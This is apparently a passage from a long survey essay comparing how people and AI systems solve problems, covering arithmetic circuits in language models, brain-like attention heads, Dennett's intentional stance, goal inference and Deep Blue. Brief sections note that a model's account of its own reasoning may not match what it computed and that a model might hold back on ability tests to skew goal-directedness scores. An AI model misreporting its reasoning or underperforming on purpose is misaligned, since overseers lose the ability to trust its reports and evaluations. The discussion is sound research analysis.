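About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or different from the intended one. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. However, the true difference between people and models could be smaller than it looks, because the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those rules had been wrong or unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would have been about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's.

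The models' scores fell sharply when they received pictures instead of digits. Even with the ability to run programs, o3 solved only 29.2 per cent of the puzzles. It gave the intended rule for 40 per cent, including many that it did not solve. Its score with pictures therefore understated how well it identified the intended ideas, whereas its score with digits overstated it.

People might also have used unintended rules if they had seen digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing the claim that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction, and that this claim fails whatever people would do with digits. The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference in strategy comes from the models and how much from the format.

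### How language models do arithmetic

A written rule may not describe the procedure that produced an answer. The grid matched the rule in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, but several procedures can produce the same grid. Arithmetic is a good place to look for the procedure because the method children learn at school is well defined, so researchers can check whether a model follows it.

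In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models released between 2021 and 2024. They used activation patching, which researchers had also used to test for look-ahead in Leela's network, to find the parts of a model that mattered when it completed an arithmetic problem such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, the main model they studied, a small set of components accounted for 96 per cent of its performance. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce the right answers.

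Most of these units responded to simple patterns in the numbers, and none of them computed the answer alone. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to a certain range of values for one of the numbers, or to other regularities.

Such rules can combine to pick out one answer. In a made-up example, one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. The rules give this answer without subtracting column by column or borrowing from the tens. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics". It differs from memorising every sum because each rule applies to many sums, and from the school method because the rules have no fixed order.

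The finding covers sums that these models answer immediately, with numbers small enough for them to process as single units. A model that writes out its working could follow the school method on paper, even if it uses a bag of heuristics to find each digit. People also use different methods in different conditions. Someone who subtracts in columns on paper may work out 226 − 68 in their head by subtracting 70 and adding 2.

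In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

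The model had presumably learned this explanation from text in which people describe how to add, and had separately learned to add. The explanation gave a correct way to solve the problem but poorly described what the network had computed. This weakens the evidence from the rules in ConceptARC, which were also models' explanations of their own answers. It weakens the evidence from the four-in-a-row study less, because deleting parts of the reasoning in that study changed the models' moves.

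### Parts of a model that resemble the brain

Researchers also look for shared strategies by comparing a network's activations with recordings from people's brains. If both respond similarly to the same items, they may be computing something similar. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the parts of a language model whose activations most resemble brain activity are also the parts that solve the problem.

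The task was to continue a sequence such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. People had seen the sequences as icons while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. The models received words or symbols. The study covered 17 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and examined their attention heads, the same kind of component researchers had studied in Leela's network.

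The eight types of sequence make 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers used electrodes at the front of the head to measure how different the brain signals were, and they also measured how different each attention head's outputs were. An attention head resembled the brain signals if it tended to separate the same types of sequence. The researchers also measured how much each attention head contributed to the right answer. Across the 17 models, the average correlation between this contribution and resemblance to the brain signals was only 0.017.

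They then removed heads from each model, starting with those that scored highest on one measure, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of heads at random.

| Which heads they removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contributed most to the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Those that best represented the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
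| Those that most resembled the brain signals | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The first row should have the largest loss, because the researchers chose those heads for their effect on the answer. The comparison with random removal is more informative about the brain-like heads, whose removal did more damage in 15 of the 17 models. The brain-like heads therefore contribute to the answer, but resemblance to the brain is a poor way to find the heads that affect it most.

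One group of attention heads attended mainly to the symbol that appeared only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. That symbol also drew people's eyes, and in all 17 models the attention of these heads matched where people looked. Yet removing these heads did less damage on average than removing heads at random. In five of the eight types of sequence, the symbol that appears once is also the answer, so we can't tell whether people looked at it because it was unusual or because they had solved the puzzle. Either way, the models could attend to the same place as people without making much use of the information there.

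Other recordings might identify more important heads, since the study used only one kind of brain signal and 28 comparisons. Removing a head may also have little effect because other heads can do the same job. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead trained language models to match brain recordings badly. Pinier and colleagues note that this made the models worse at other tasks. The two results are compatible because training can change the whole network, whereas removing heads tests only the parts the researchers select.

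### Do people and models take the same test?

Firestone's argument about fair comparisons applies to most of these studies. In four-in-a-row, people saw a board, while the language models received a line of letters and digits in which 9/9/9/9 stood for four empty rows. A person can see at a glance that three pieces lie on a diagonal, but a model has to work this out from the text. This extra step could make the model's predictions less reliable a few moves ahead and help explain why its deeper analysis had so little effect.

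We could test whether the format caused the difference by giving people the same line of text as the models, or by giving the models a form of the board that makes diagonals easier to detect. If the difference disappeared, we should conclude that the format was the cause. But the models would still have used a different strategy from people in the original test, even if that test was unfair and misled us about what they can do.

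People also differ from one another, so there may be no single human strategy. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, studied this variation using puzzles with three to eight correct answers, such as making 24 from four numbers or finding a shortest path through a maze. They recruited 521 people and ran three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 100 times on each puzzle.

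Variety is scored from 0, if every correct answer is the same, to 1, if all the possible answers are equally common. With four possible answers, for example, a group that chooses one of them 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent would score about 0.42. People averaged 0.82 across the 100 main puzzles, Claude 0.48, Gemini 0.45 and GPT 0.29. On the Sudoku puzzles, GPT chose the same answer almost every time. The models' answers were also more similar to one another's than to people's.

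People's answers varied more than the model's, but this compares many people with repeated runs of one model. A single person who met the same puzzle 100 times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, might also keep choosing the same answer. The comparison therefore shows that running one model many times is a poor substitute for asking many people, but it does not show that each person's choices vary more than a model's.

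Two other findings do not depend on how varied the answers were. Highlighting some of the squares or mirroring a puzzle changed the models' choices more than people's, although the correct answers stayed the same. Having just solved a similar puzzle influenced people more than the models.

The researchers also compared which puzzles took the most effort, measured by response time for people and length of reasoning for models. Among puzzles of the same type, those that took people longer also tended to take models more reasoning. This pattern did not hold across types. Arithmetic took people the longest but required the least reasoning from models, while mazes required the most reasoning from models but took people less time than average.

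## Can a machine's intentions be read from its moves?

Studies of how people and machines solve problems usually take the solver's goal for granted. When van Opheusden and colleagues estimated how far ahead people look in four-in-a-row, for example, they assumed the players wanted to win. If a player might want something else, the same moves could result from a different way of thinking.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

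The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it makes sense to explain a system's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, and his main example was a chess computer. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways for an opponent to predict the computer's next move.

An opponent who takes the *physical stance* predicts what the machine will do from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature. In principle this would work for every move, but in practice there are far too many details to track. The stance is most useful when something has broken. For example, anyone can predict that a computer with no power will not reply.

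From the *design stance*, the opponent predicts the computer's moves by following its program step by step, assuming every part works as designed. We predict a typewriter the same way when we expect its bell to ring near the end of a line. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which the opponent asks which move would be best, given the computer's goals and information, and expects the computer to play that move. This takes much less work than following the program, but it assumes that the program is good at choosing moves.

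The design stance does better than the intentional stance when a program fails to play the best move, as with the horizon effect. Someone who knows how far the program searches can predict mistakes that an opponent expecting the best move would not foresee. The intentional stance also predicts poorly if several moves are equally good, or if the program is too weak to find the best one.

Dennett observed that when such a prediction fails, we rarely conclude straight away that the other player is irrational. We first suppose that they missed something or wanted something else. This makes the intentional stance flexible, but it also means a single surprising move can hardly ever refute it.

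### Is being predictable enough?

In 1971 Dennett said that we can predict chess computers by treating them as if they have beliefs, and that the predictions are the same whatever we call the states we attribute to them. He did not claim that the computers really have beliefs. In a 1981 essay he went further, arguing that a system really does have beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts its behaviour in a wide range of situations.

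His reason was that the method finds a real pattern that other methods miss. Suppose Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would know which keys he was about to press to buy some shares. But they would not see that he could have bought the same shares by pressing different keys or picking up a telephone. To see what these possibilities have in common, they would need to know what he wanted.

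Realists about the mind object that two systems could behave identically but work quite differently inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Actual chess programs can differ in a similar way. In an ending with few pieces, a tablebase, which looks up stored results, can choose the same moves as a program that searches to the end of the game, but only the search program works out the consequences of those moves as it plays. If a plan is something inside a player that produces its moves, the tablebase has no plan.

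Dennett answered examples like Block's by arguing that a table big enough for open-ended conversation could not exist, so any real system whose behaviour we can predict in so many situations must have a rich internal organisation. This is a good answer for conversation but not for chess endings, where the tables do exist. Dennett could reply that we can predict a tablebase only in a narrow range of situations, since any change to the rules makes it useless.

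Dennett's view allows that systems with the same goals can compute their moves differently. If he is right, a player's moves can be good evidence of what it wants without revealing its computational strategy.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Dennett noted that a weaker player may be unable to work out a computer's best move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, pointed out that the weaker player can still predict who will win. Yudkowsky rarely plays chess. To guess the next move of either Kasparov or an ordinary grandmaster, he could only look for the best move himself, so he would make the same guesses for both. But he would expect Kasparov to win a game between them, so his belief that Kasparov is stronger is a prediction about the result.

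An observer can be far better at predicting a player's results than the player's moves. If an observer has a 40 per cent chance of guessing each move correctly, and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all 40 of the player's moves in a game right is 0.4^40, or less than one in a quadrillion. Yet if the player is rated 400 points above the opponent, the observer can confidently forecast an expected score of 0.91.

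Yudkowsky also imagined a program that picks its moves at random, giving each move the probability he would assign to Kasparov playing it. At every turn, he would make the same predictions about the program as about Kasparov, but he would expect to beat the program and lose to Kasparov. A surprising move by the program would probably be a blunder, while a surprising move by Kasparov would probably mean that Kasparov had seen something Yudkowsky had missed.

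We can predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. For example, we can expect a room with a thermostat to be at 20 degrees tomorrow without knowing when the heating will come on. The heating responds to the weather, so different weather leads to the same temperature. A pinball also ends up somewhere predictable, at the bottom of the machine, but it will not climb over a barrier to get there. The best sign that a system is aiming at a result is that it finds another route when the first is blocked.

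This kind of forecast assumes that we know the goal. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict the turns, but he expects to arrive. A friend who wanted him to miss his flight could use the same skill to make him miss it.

Chess ratings make it easy to overlook the assumption that players are trying to win. A player who deliberately loses half their games will have a lower rating, which will predict their results but not explain why they lose. The player's goal matters more when conditions change. If a draw is enough to win a tournament, a player who wants to win it may play for a draw, and we could not learn that from the rating.

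### Three reasons to leave a rook

Reading a player's intentions means working backward from the moves to the goal. Suppose White can take a pawn, but doing so leaves a rook undefended. If Black then takes the rook, White can checkmate on the next move. White's only other reasonable move protects the rook and keeps the game level. A pawn is worth 1 point and a rook 5. The table shows how players who search one, two or three plies ahead rate the two moves, and which move each would choose.

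| Plies searched | Score for taking the pawn | Score for protecting the rook | If White wants to win | If White wants to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | Takes the pawn | Protects the rook |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | Protects the rook | Takes the pawn |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | Takes the pawn | Protects the rook |

A player who looks one ply ahead sees only the extra pawn. At two plies, White sees Black take the rook. At three plies, White sees the checkmate and expects Black to leave the rook alone, so White wins a pawn. Three of the six players therefore leave the rook to be taken: one has set a trap, one has overlooked the danger, and one is trying to lose.

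If Black takes the rook, we can tell from White's next move whether White wants to win or lose. Checkmate is then one ply away, so both players who want to win will see it and play it, while the one who wants to lose will avoid it. To tell the other two apart, we could give them a similar position with no checkmate. The player who searches three plies will protect the rook, and the player who searches one ply will take the pawn again.

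### Why more moves may not be enough

Those two tests are enough only because the table allows two goals and three ways of searching. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows what happens if we allow any goal and any way of planning.

They divide an agent into two parts. The *reward function*, R, gives a score to each action in each situation, according to what the agent wants. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. If π is what the agent would do in every possible situation, a planner and a reward function explain the agent's behaviour when

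p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy π completely, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing. Even then, every reward function fits, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces π anyway. The behaviour also fits an agent that wants nothing and acts entirely from habit, or a perfectly rational agent that wants only to do whatever it does at each moment.

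Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits equally well. Let −p be a planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Kasparov might want to win and be very good at choosing moves that help him do so, or he might want to lose and be so bad at it that he always chooses the moves he should avoid. Both explanations predict the same move in every position, even when he can give checkmate, so no further test of his play could show which is right.

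Simplicity gives little reason to reject the second explanation in favor of the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the opposite explanation is only slightly longer, because it just adds two changes of sign. The explanation from habit is about as short as any explanation can be, because every explanation has to contain enough information to produce π, and this one contains little else.

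They also argue, but have not proved, that a sensible account of a person would be longer than these trivial ones, because it has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large each bias is. The claim seems less likely to hold for a chess engine, since "search for a win" briefly describes much of what the engine does. But even if the sensible account of an engine is as short as the trivial ones, simplicity is no reason to prefer it.

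Even if both explanations predict the same moves, which might make someone who agrees with Dennett ask why the choice between them matters, it affects how we should help the player. Suppose an assistant can correct one of Kasparov's moves. It should suggest a stronger move if he wants to win and a blunder if he wants to lose.

### What else could tell us the goal?

In Dennett's intentional stance, the observer avoids this problem by assuming that the player is roughly rational, which rules out a Kasparov who wants to lose but always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption *normative*, because it is about what counts as a sensible choice and cannot come from observed behaviour alone. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's intentions.

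A common assumption in machine learning is that an agent's mistakes are random. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × value of the action),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Observers can then work out roughly what the agent wants from the actions it chooses most often. This fails if the mistakes follow a pattern. A player who searches only one ply will leave rooks undefended again and again, and will look like someone who wants to lose them. Owain Evans and colleagues have tried to avoid this by estimating an agent's preferences and certain biases, such as short-sighted planning, at the same time.

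A system's history is also evidence of its intentions. Stockfish's developers keep the changes that help it win, which is a good reason to think that it aims to win, whatever we make of a particular move. Dennett similarly argues that if imaginary creatures on another planet are the product of natural selection, we can suppose that they generally act in ways that help them survive and reproduce. But history shows only what selection favoured, and a system may have learned to pursue something else that happened to go along with success during training.

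It may also help to look inside the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens could beat it. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and both players show their cards. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win.

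If Alice wants the money, she might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is more than half. If she wants Bob to win, she might judge from his confidence that he has the better hand, and call because her chance is less than half. Both procedures lead her to call, but someone who could read her reasoning would see which one she was using.

We could also tell them apart by watching Alice in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards. So the example shows that looking inside can save time, but not that it can separate explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation. To read a procedure, we also need to know what its parts stand for. A programmer's labels make this easy, but brains and neural networks have no labels. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead in Leela's network, but they had to work out what its activations represented.

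### Deep Blue's rook move in 1997

A rook move from the first game of the 1997 match shows how an observer can misread a machine. Deep Blue was playing Black and losing. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* records that it moved its rook from d5 to d1 on move 44. Kasparov then pushed a pawn to within one square of promotion and won at once.

Deep Blue's designers say that a bug caused the move. Hsu described it in his 2002 book, *Behind Deep Blue*, in a passage that BB+ quotes on a chess forum in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* The machine should have moved the rook to f5, which would have prolonged the game, but the bug made it play the losing move instead. The team had known about the bug for more than a month, and it had also cost Deep Blue Jr, a related machine, a pawn in a training match. Joseph Hoane fixed it that night.

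Campbell, another of the designers, told Foo for *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that the program had been calculating how to hold out as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a random move. The story became widely known in 2012, when Nate Silver included Campbell's account in a book. Some reports presented it as new, although Hsu had published it ten years earlier.

It is less certain how Kasparov interpreted the move. Boyd recounts in a radio essay Silver's argument that Kasparov took it for a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. He suspected that Kasparov then overestimated the machine in the second game and resigned a position he might have drawn, but he called this a theory. Kasparov replied through his aide, Mig Greengard, that the idea was ridiculous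 and that the move had no effect on him.

According to Greengard, Kasparov's shock came in the second game. Kasparov set a trap that usually worked against computers, and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. Later in the game, Deep Blue made a mistake that might have let him draw, but he assumed a computer would not have allowed a draw. Greengard and Campbell both think Kasparov gave the machine too much credit, but they disagree about why.

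Some accounts confuse the two games. A 2012 article by Finley connects the bug with a move that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praised for "defending while ahead". Deep Blue was losing when it made the rook move in the first game, so Seirawan must have meant a different move. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* treats the claim that the bug decided the match as speculation, which is fair because there is much better evidence for the bug than for its effect on Kasparov.

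It would have been reasonable to suspect a deep plan. Suppose that 1 in 20 of a strong machine's moves seems inexplicable but has a good reason behind it, while a bug produces an inexplicable move only once in 2,000. An inexplicable move is then 100 times as likely to have a good reason behind it as to come from a bug. The result of the game could not settle the question, because Deep Blue would probably have lost whatever it played. Its designers could tell that the move came from a bug because they knew which move the program should have made and had seen the same bug before.

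### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Some researchers have tried to quantify Dennett's idea by calling a system more *goal-directed* the better they can predict its behavior from a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an early version from 2018, in which Laurent Orseau and colleagues calculated the probability that a system is better described as an agent than as a device. They tested this method only in small grid worlds.

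MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare predictions based on a goal with random guesses. In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. They suppose that the mouse wants the cheese, consider every level of skill it might have, and use the level that predicts its moves best. For a choice between two moves, the score is

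average log-probability of the moves under the best prediction − log(1/2).

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of its moves, using natural logarithms, is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

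A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This makes sense if the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign when the mouse gets the cheese less often than it would by chance. But we still couldn't tell from the score whether the mouse dislikes cheese or wants it and always chooses the wrong direction.

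The score also depends on what the goal is about. If a goal can be about the mouse's own movements, any mouse with completely fixed habits gets the maximum, because we can say that it wants to move exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals about the state of the world. But a mouse pursuing something the researchers did not think to measure may then get a low score, so a low score means only that they have not found evidence of a goal.

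The difficulty of the goal matters too. In another test, an agent had to reach a target in a 4-by-10 grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers made the target larger, the agent's score for reaching it fell, even though it still behaved perfectly. Many ways of moving around the grid now led to the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. Similarly, beating a beginner is weaker evidence that a chess player is trying to win than beating a grandmaster.

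### Do language models pursue goals?

Maia sometimes leaves a rook undefended because its developers trained it to predict the moves of amateurs. We would expect such mistakes if we assumed that Maia was trying to play like an amateur, but not if we assumed that it was trying to win. A language model that makes the same mistake could similarly be imitating weak games in its training data. It might also have lost track of the board, or be following a user's request to lose. We could ask the model why it made the move, but its explanation may not describe how it chose, and some models write out reasoning that has little effect on their choice.

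*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate what a model can do from how hard it tries. It uses tasks with blocks, such as measuring them and building the tallest tower. The researchers test the abilities that a task requires and estimate how well the model would do if it used them fully. They then calculate

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

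If random choices would produce a tower 20 centimetres high, and the model could build one of 60 centimetres but builds one of 50, its score is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.75. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it does the best it can with its measurements. Similarly, a chess player who can search only one ply may leave a rook undefended and still be trying as hard as possible to win.

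This measure starts from a goal the researchers gave the model. A low score suggests that the model is not fully pursuing that goal, but does not indicate what it might be pursuing instead. The measure also relies on the model doing its best in the tests of ability. If the model holds back in those as well, the researchers will underestimate its ability, and its score will be too high.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a model's behaviour and examines its internal representations. After checking the model's basic abilities, the researchers change the layout of a grid without making the task harder and see whether the model behaves the same way. They also give it tasks with more than one goal. If the model seems to pursue a goal only in some layouts, that goal is a poor explanation of what it does.

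*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective, whether based on behaviour or internal mechanisms. It proposes instead to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The objection has some force, because researchers always have to choose which goals to consider and which outcomes to measure. But once they have chosen, others can repeat the calculation and get the same result, and can check whether a goal that predicted a model's behaviour in one set of grids still predicts it in new ones.

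## How varied can intelligence be?

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Exhaustive search was impossible, so they expected a strong program to need rules of thumb like a person's. Deep Blue was a successful chess machine, but psychologists learned little about Kasparov from it. Some writers concluded that programmers had wasted an opportunity, others that they had built a different kind of intelligence, and others that chess doesn't require intelligence.

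### Chess as a fruit fly

In the mid-1960s, physicists in Moscow complained that the mathematician Alexander Kronrod was using their computer for a chess match. He reportedly replied that chess was the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, John McCarthy (1989) explains the comparison by imagining a critic who tells the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to study elephants because they are more useful. Morgan could have answered that fruit flies are cheap to feed, thousands fit in a bottle, and a new generation takes two weeks.

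McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought chess had not fulfilled this role. After Deep Blue's victory, his *AI as Sport* (1997) compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing, producing some science but mainly very fast flies. Most people who wrote chess programs wanted to win tournaments or sell machines, and had little reason to publish how their programs worked.

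One of McCarthy's examples was an endgame from Hans Berliner's 1974 thesis, in which only the two kings and one white pawn can move. Berliner had used it to show that programs lacked overall plans. By 1989, the programs at the world computer championship could solve it in 3 to 20 seconds by brute force. McCarthy thought a person would instead notice that Black's king has to stay within a group of eight squares to stop the pawn from promoting, so it can't interfere while White's king goes around the other pawns to capture one. A person who sees this doesn't need to consider Black's individual moves.

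The plan takes at most 10 moves. If White's king started further away, it would take 14, but McCarthy thought a person would find it just as easily. He based this on his own analysis, not on observations of players. An experiment could test it by moving the king further away and timing people's answers.

McCarthy also thought people divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and analyse each part before considering how they interact. He thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as usual, but programs could not search deeply. If the wider board had four times as many legal moves, a full-width search of 36 billion positions would reach only 4.9 plies instead of 6.8.

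McCarthy was right that programmers had abandoned several human methods without understanding them, but he went too far in claiming that computers would need one of those methods, dividing the board into parts, to play Go well. AlphaGo's designers did not program it to divide the board, although its networks may have learned to do something similar.

McCarthy also claimed that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a person. In a discussion quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the programmer Anthony Cozzie replied that the brain compares a position with several hundred thousand remembered ones, and that this takes far more computation than a conventional search. Neither claim is well supported without a common scale for measuring computation in brains and computers.

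### Another kind of intelligence, or none?

In 1996, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told the New York Times that he had once believed chess required thought and now realised it did not. He said people might think deeply about chess, but a machine could play without doing so, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly. The comparison can't settle the matter, because both men accepted that the machine got the same result by a different method. They disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to the result or the method.

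McDermott had a stronger argument against people who dismissed Deep Blue because it searched "blindly". An explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, or it will leave something unexplained. Suppose a grandmaster chooses a move by unconsciously comparing the position with 10,000 others. We call this insight because the right comparison simply comes to mind. If a computer did the same, we could watch it check all 10,000 positions, and the process would look as blind as Deep Blue's search.

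This shows that blind steps don't rule out intelligence, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue had any. McDermott himself called it only "a little bit" intelligent because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

The blog Mind Hacks complains that people treated chess as a test of intelligence until computers passed it, and then changed the test. That can be unfair, but Deep Blue gave people a good reason to reconsider the test by playing chess well without general abilities such as holding a conversation or recognising a chess piece. It had been natural to assume that a machine would need similar abilities, because people who play chess well have them.

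### Block's stored conversations

If the method matters, some method should produce intelligent behaviour without intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block offered his conversation machine as an example to argue against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone says to it.

Block imagines programmers who prepare for every possible conversation of up to an hour. They store one sensible reply to each possible opening remark, then one to everything the other person could say next, and so on. During a conversation, the machine only has to find the right place in this tree of remarks and replies and print the stored reply. Block argues that the machine is possible in principle, that it behaves intelligently, and that it is not intelligent. If he is right on all three points, intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence.

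Dennett objects to the first premise, arguing that such a large table could not exist. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each remark reduces the number to about 10^750, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Block answers that he is criticising a claim about what intelligence *is*. If someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone, we could refute the definition by describing a married man who lives alone, whether or not one existed. A machine that could never be built can refute a definition of intelligence in the same way, as long as its description contains no contradiction. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot reply that Alan Turing, who proposed conversation as a test for machines, never offered it as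 a definition and only needed it to work in the actual world. Both points can be correct, because Block's machine refutes the definition but is too large to exist, so conversation remains good evidence of intelligence in practice.

The second premise, that the machine behaves intelligently, is harder to deny than it may seem. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table must also store a delay for each reply. We could then learn nothing about how the machine works from its response times. The machine could even learn, or seem to learn, the rules of a new game during the conversation, because the programmers would have prepared for that too.

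Critics object that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, while a person could continue indefinitely. Block replies that people have limits too, since they die and their memories may fill up. Someone could answer that people could continue if they had unlimited memory, but this explains their ability by what goes on inside them, which is the kind of explanation Block's opponents wanted to avoid.

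The third premise is the most doubtful. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because every clever reply is one that a programmer thought of. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability.

McDermott replies that nobody needs to have thought of the answers. If researchers had a program that accurately modelled a human mind, another program could convert it into a table by working out the first program's reply in every possible conversation. The table would be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott argues that anyone who thinks the original has mental states should think the table does too.

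Chess tablebases show that McDermott is right about the programmers. Thompson's endgame table contained moves that he had never thought of and couldn't explain, so it was not repeating his ideas. But the table does not show that McDermott is right about intelligence, because that depends on whether to count the large amount of computing that went into building it. Using the table takes almost none. Block judges a machine only by what it does when it answers, while McDermott also counts the work that produced the table. The same question arises for a chess network that learned from Stockfish's searches and plays without searching.

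Block also argues that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. This argument doesn't depend on who wrote the answers, but he admits that he can't say exactly what the richness is.

### Is efficiency part of intelligence?

Some researchers have argued that intelligence requires efficiency. Newell and Simon held that its task is to keep the amount of search from growing exponentially. David Dowe and Alan Hájek similarly proposed requiring a machine to pass Turing's test with a program of reasonable size, which would force it to compress what it knows about the world. In Nim, the binary rule meets this requirement better than a table of positions, because the rule doesn't get longer as the piles grow.

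Block objects that this requirement is either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to delay exponential growth long enough to finish the task, a smaller version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also work only on problems of limited size. This objection is less serious if efficiency is a matter of degree. Stockfish still faces a growing game tree, but it handles that growth far better than a program that examines every move.

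A harder case for the efficiency view is Block's computer that predicts what you will say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation, yet Block thinks it is merely doing physics. Others may think an exact simulation of a person would be intelligent, so this example is unlikely to persuade anyone who disagrees with him about the table.

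Anyone who adds efficiency to the requirements for intelligence accepts Block's main conclusion, that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. That conclusion still allows an intelligent system to work differently from people. Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and write scientific papers with us but process information very differently. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

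### The space of possible minds

Aaron Sloman argued in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984) that researchers should compare the many abilities of people, animals and machines, and the designs that make these abilities possible, instead of looking for a single line between things with minds and things without. He later distinguished between a space of designs and a space of *niches*, which are sets of requirements a design might have to meet. Several designs may suit the same niche, each with different advantages, as Stockfish and Leela do in chess.

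In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. We can't infer much from this about how different they are. For example, we could write infinitely many Nim programs by adding useless steps to the binary rule, and they would all win in the same way. A useful classification of possible minds would have to group designs by differences that matter, such as what they can learn or how they fail.

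The psychologist Thomas Griffiths gave a reason to expect important differences between human and machine intelligence. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he argued that three limits have shaped human intelligence. People have short lives, so they must learn from little experience. Each person has only one brain, so people must break problems into parts and choose what to think about. People also can't copy what is in one brain into another, so they need language and teaching to build on what others have learned.

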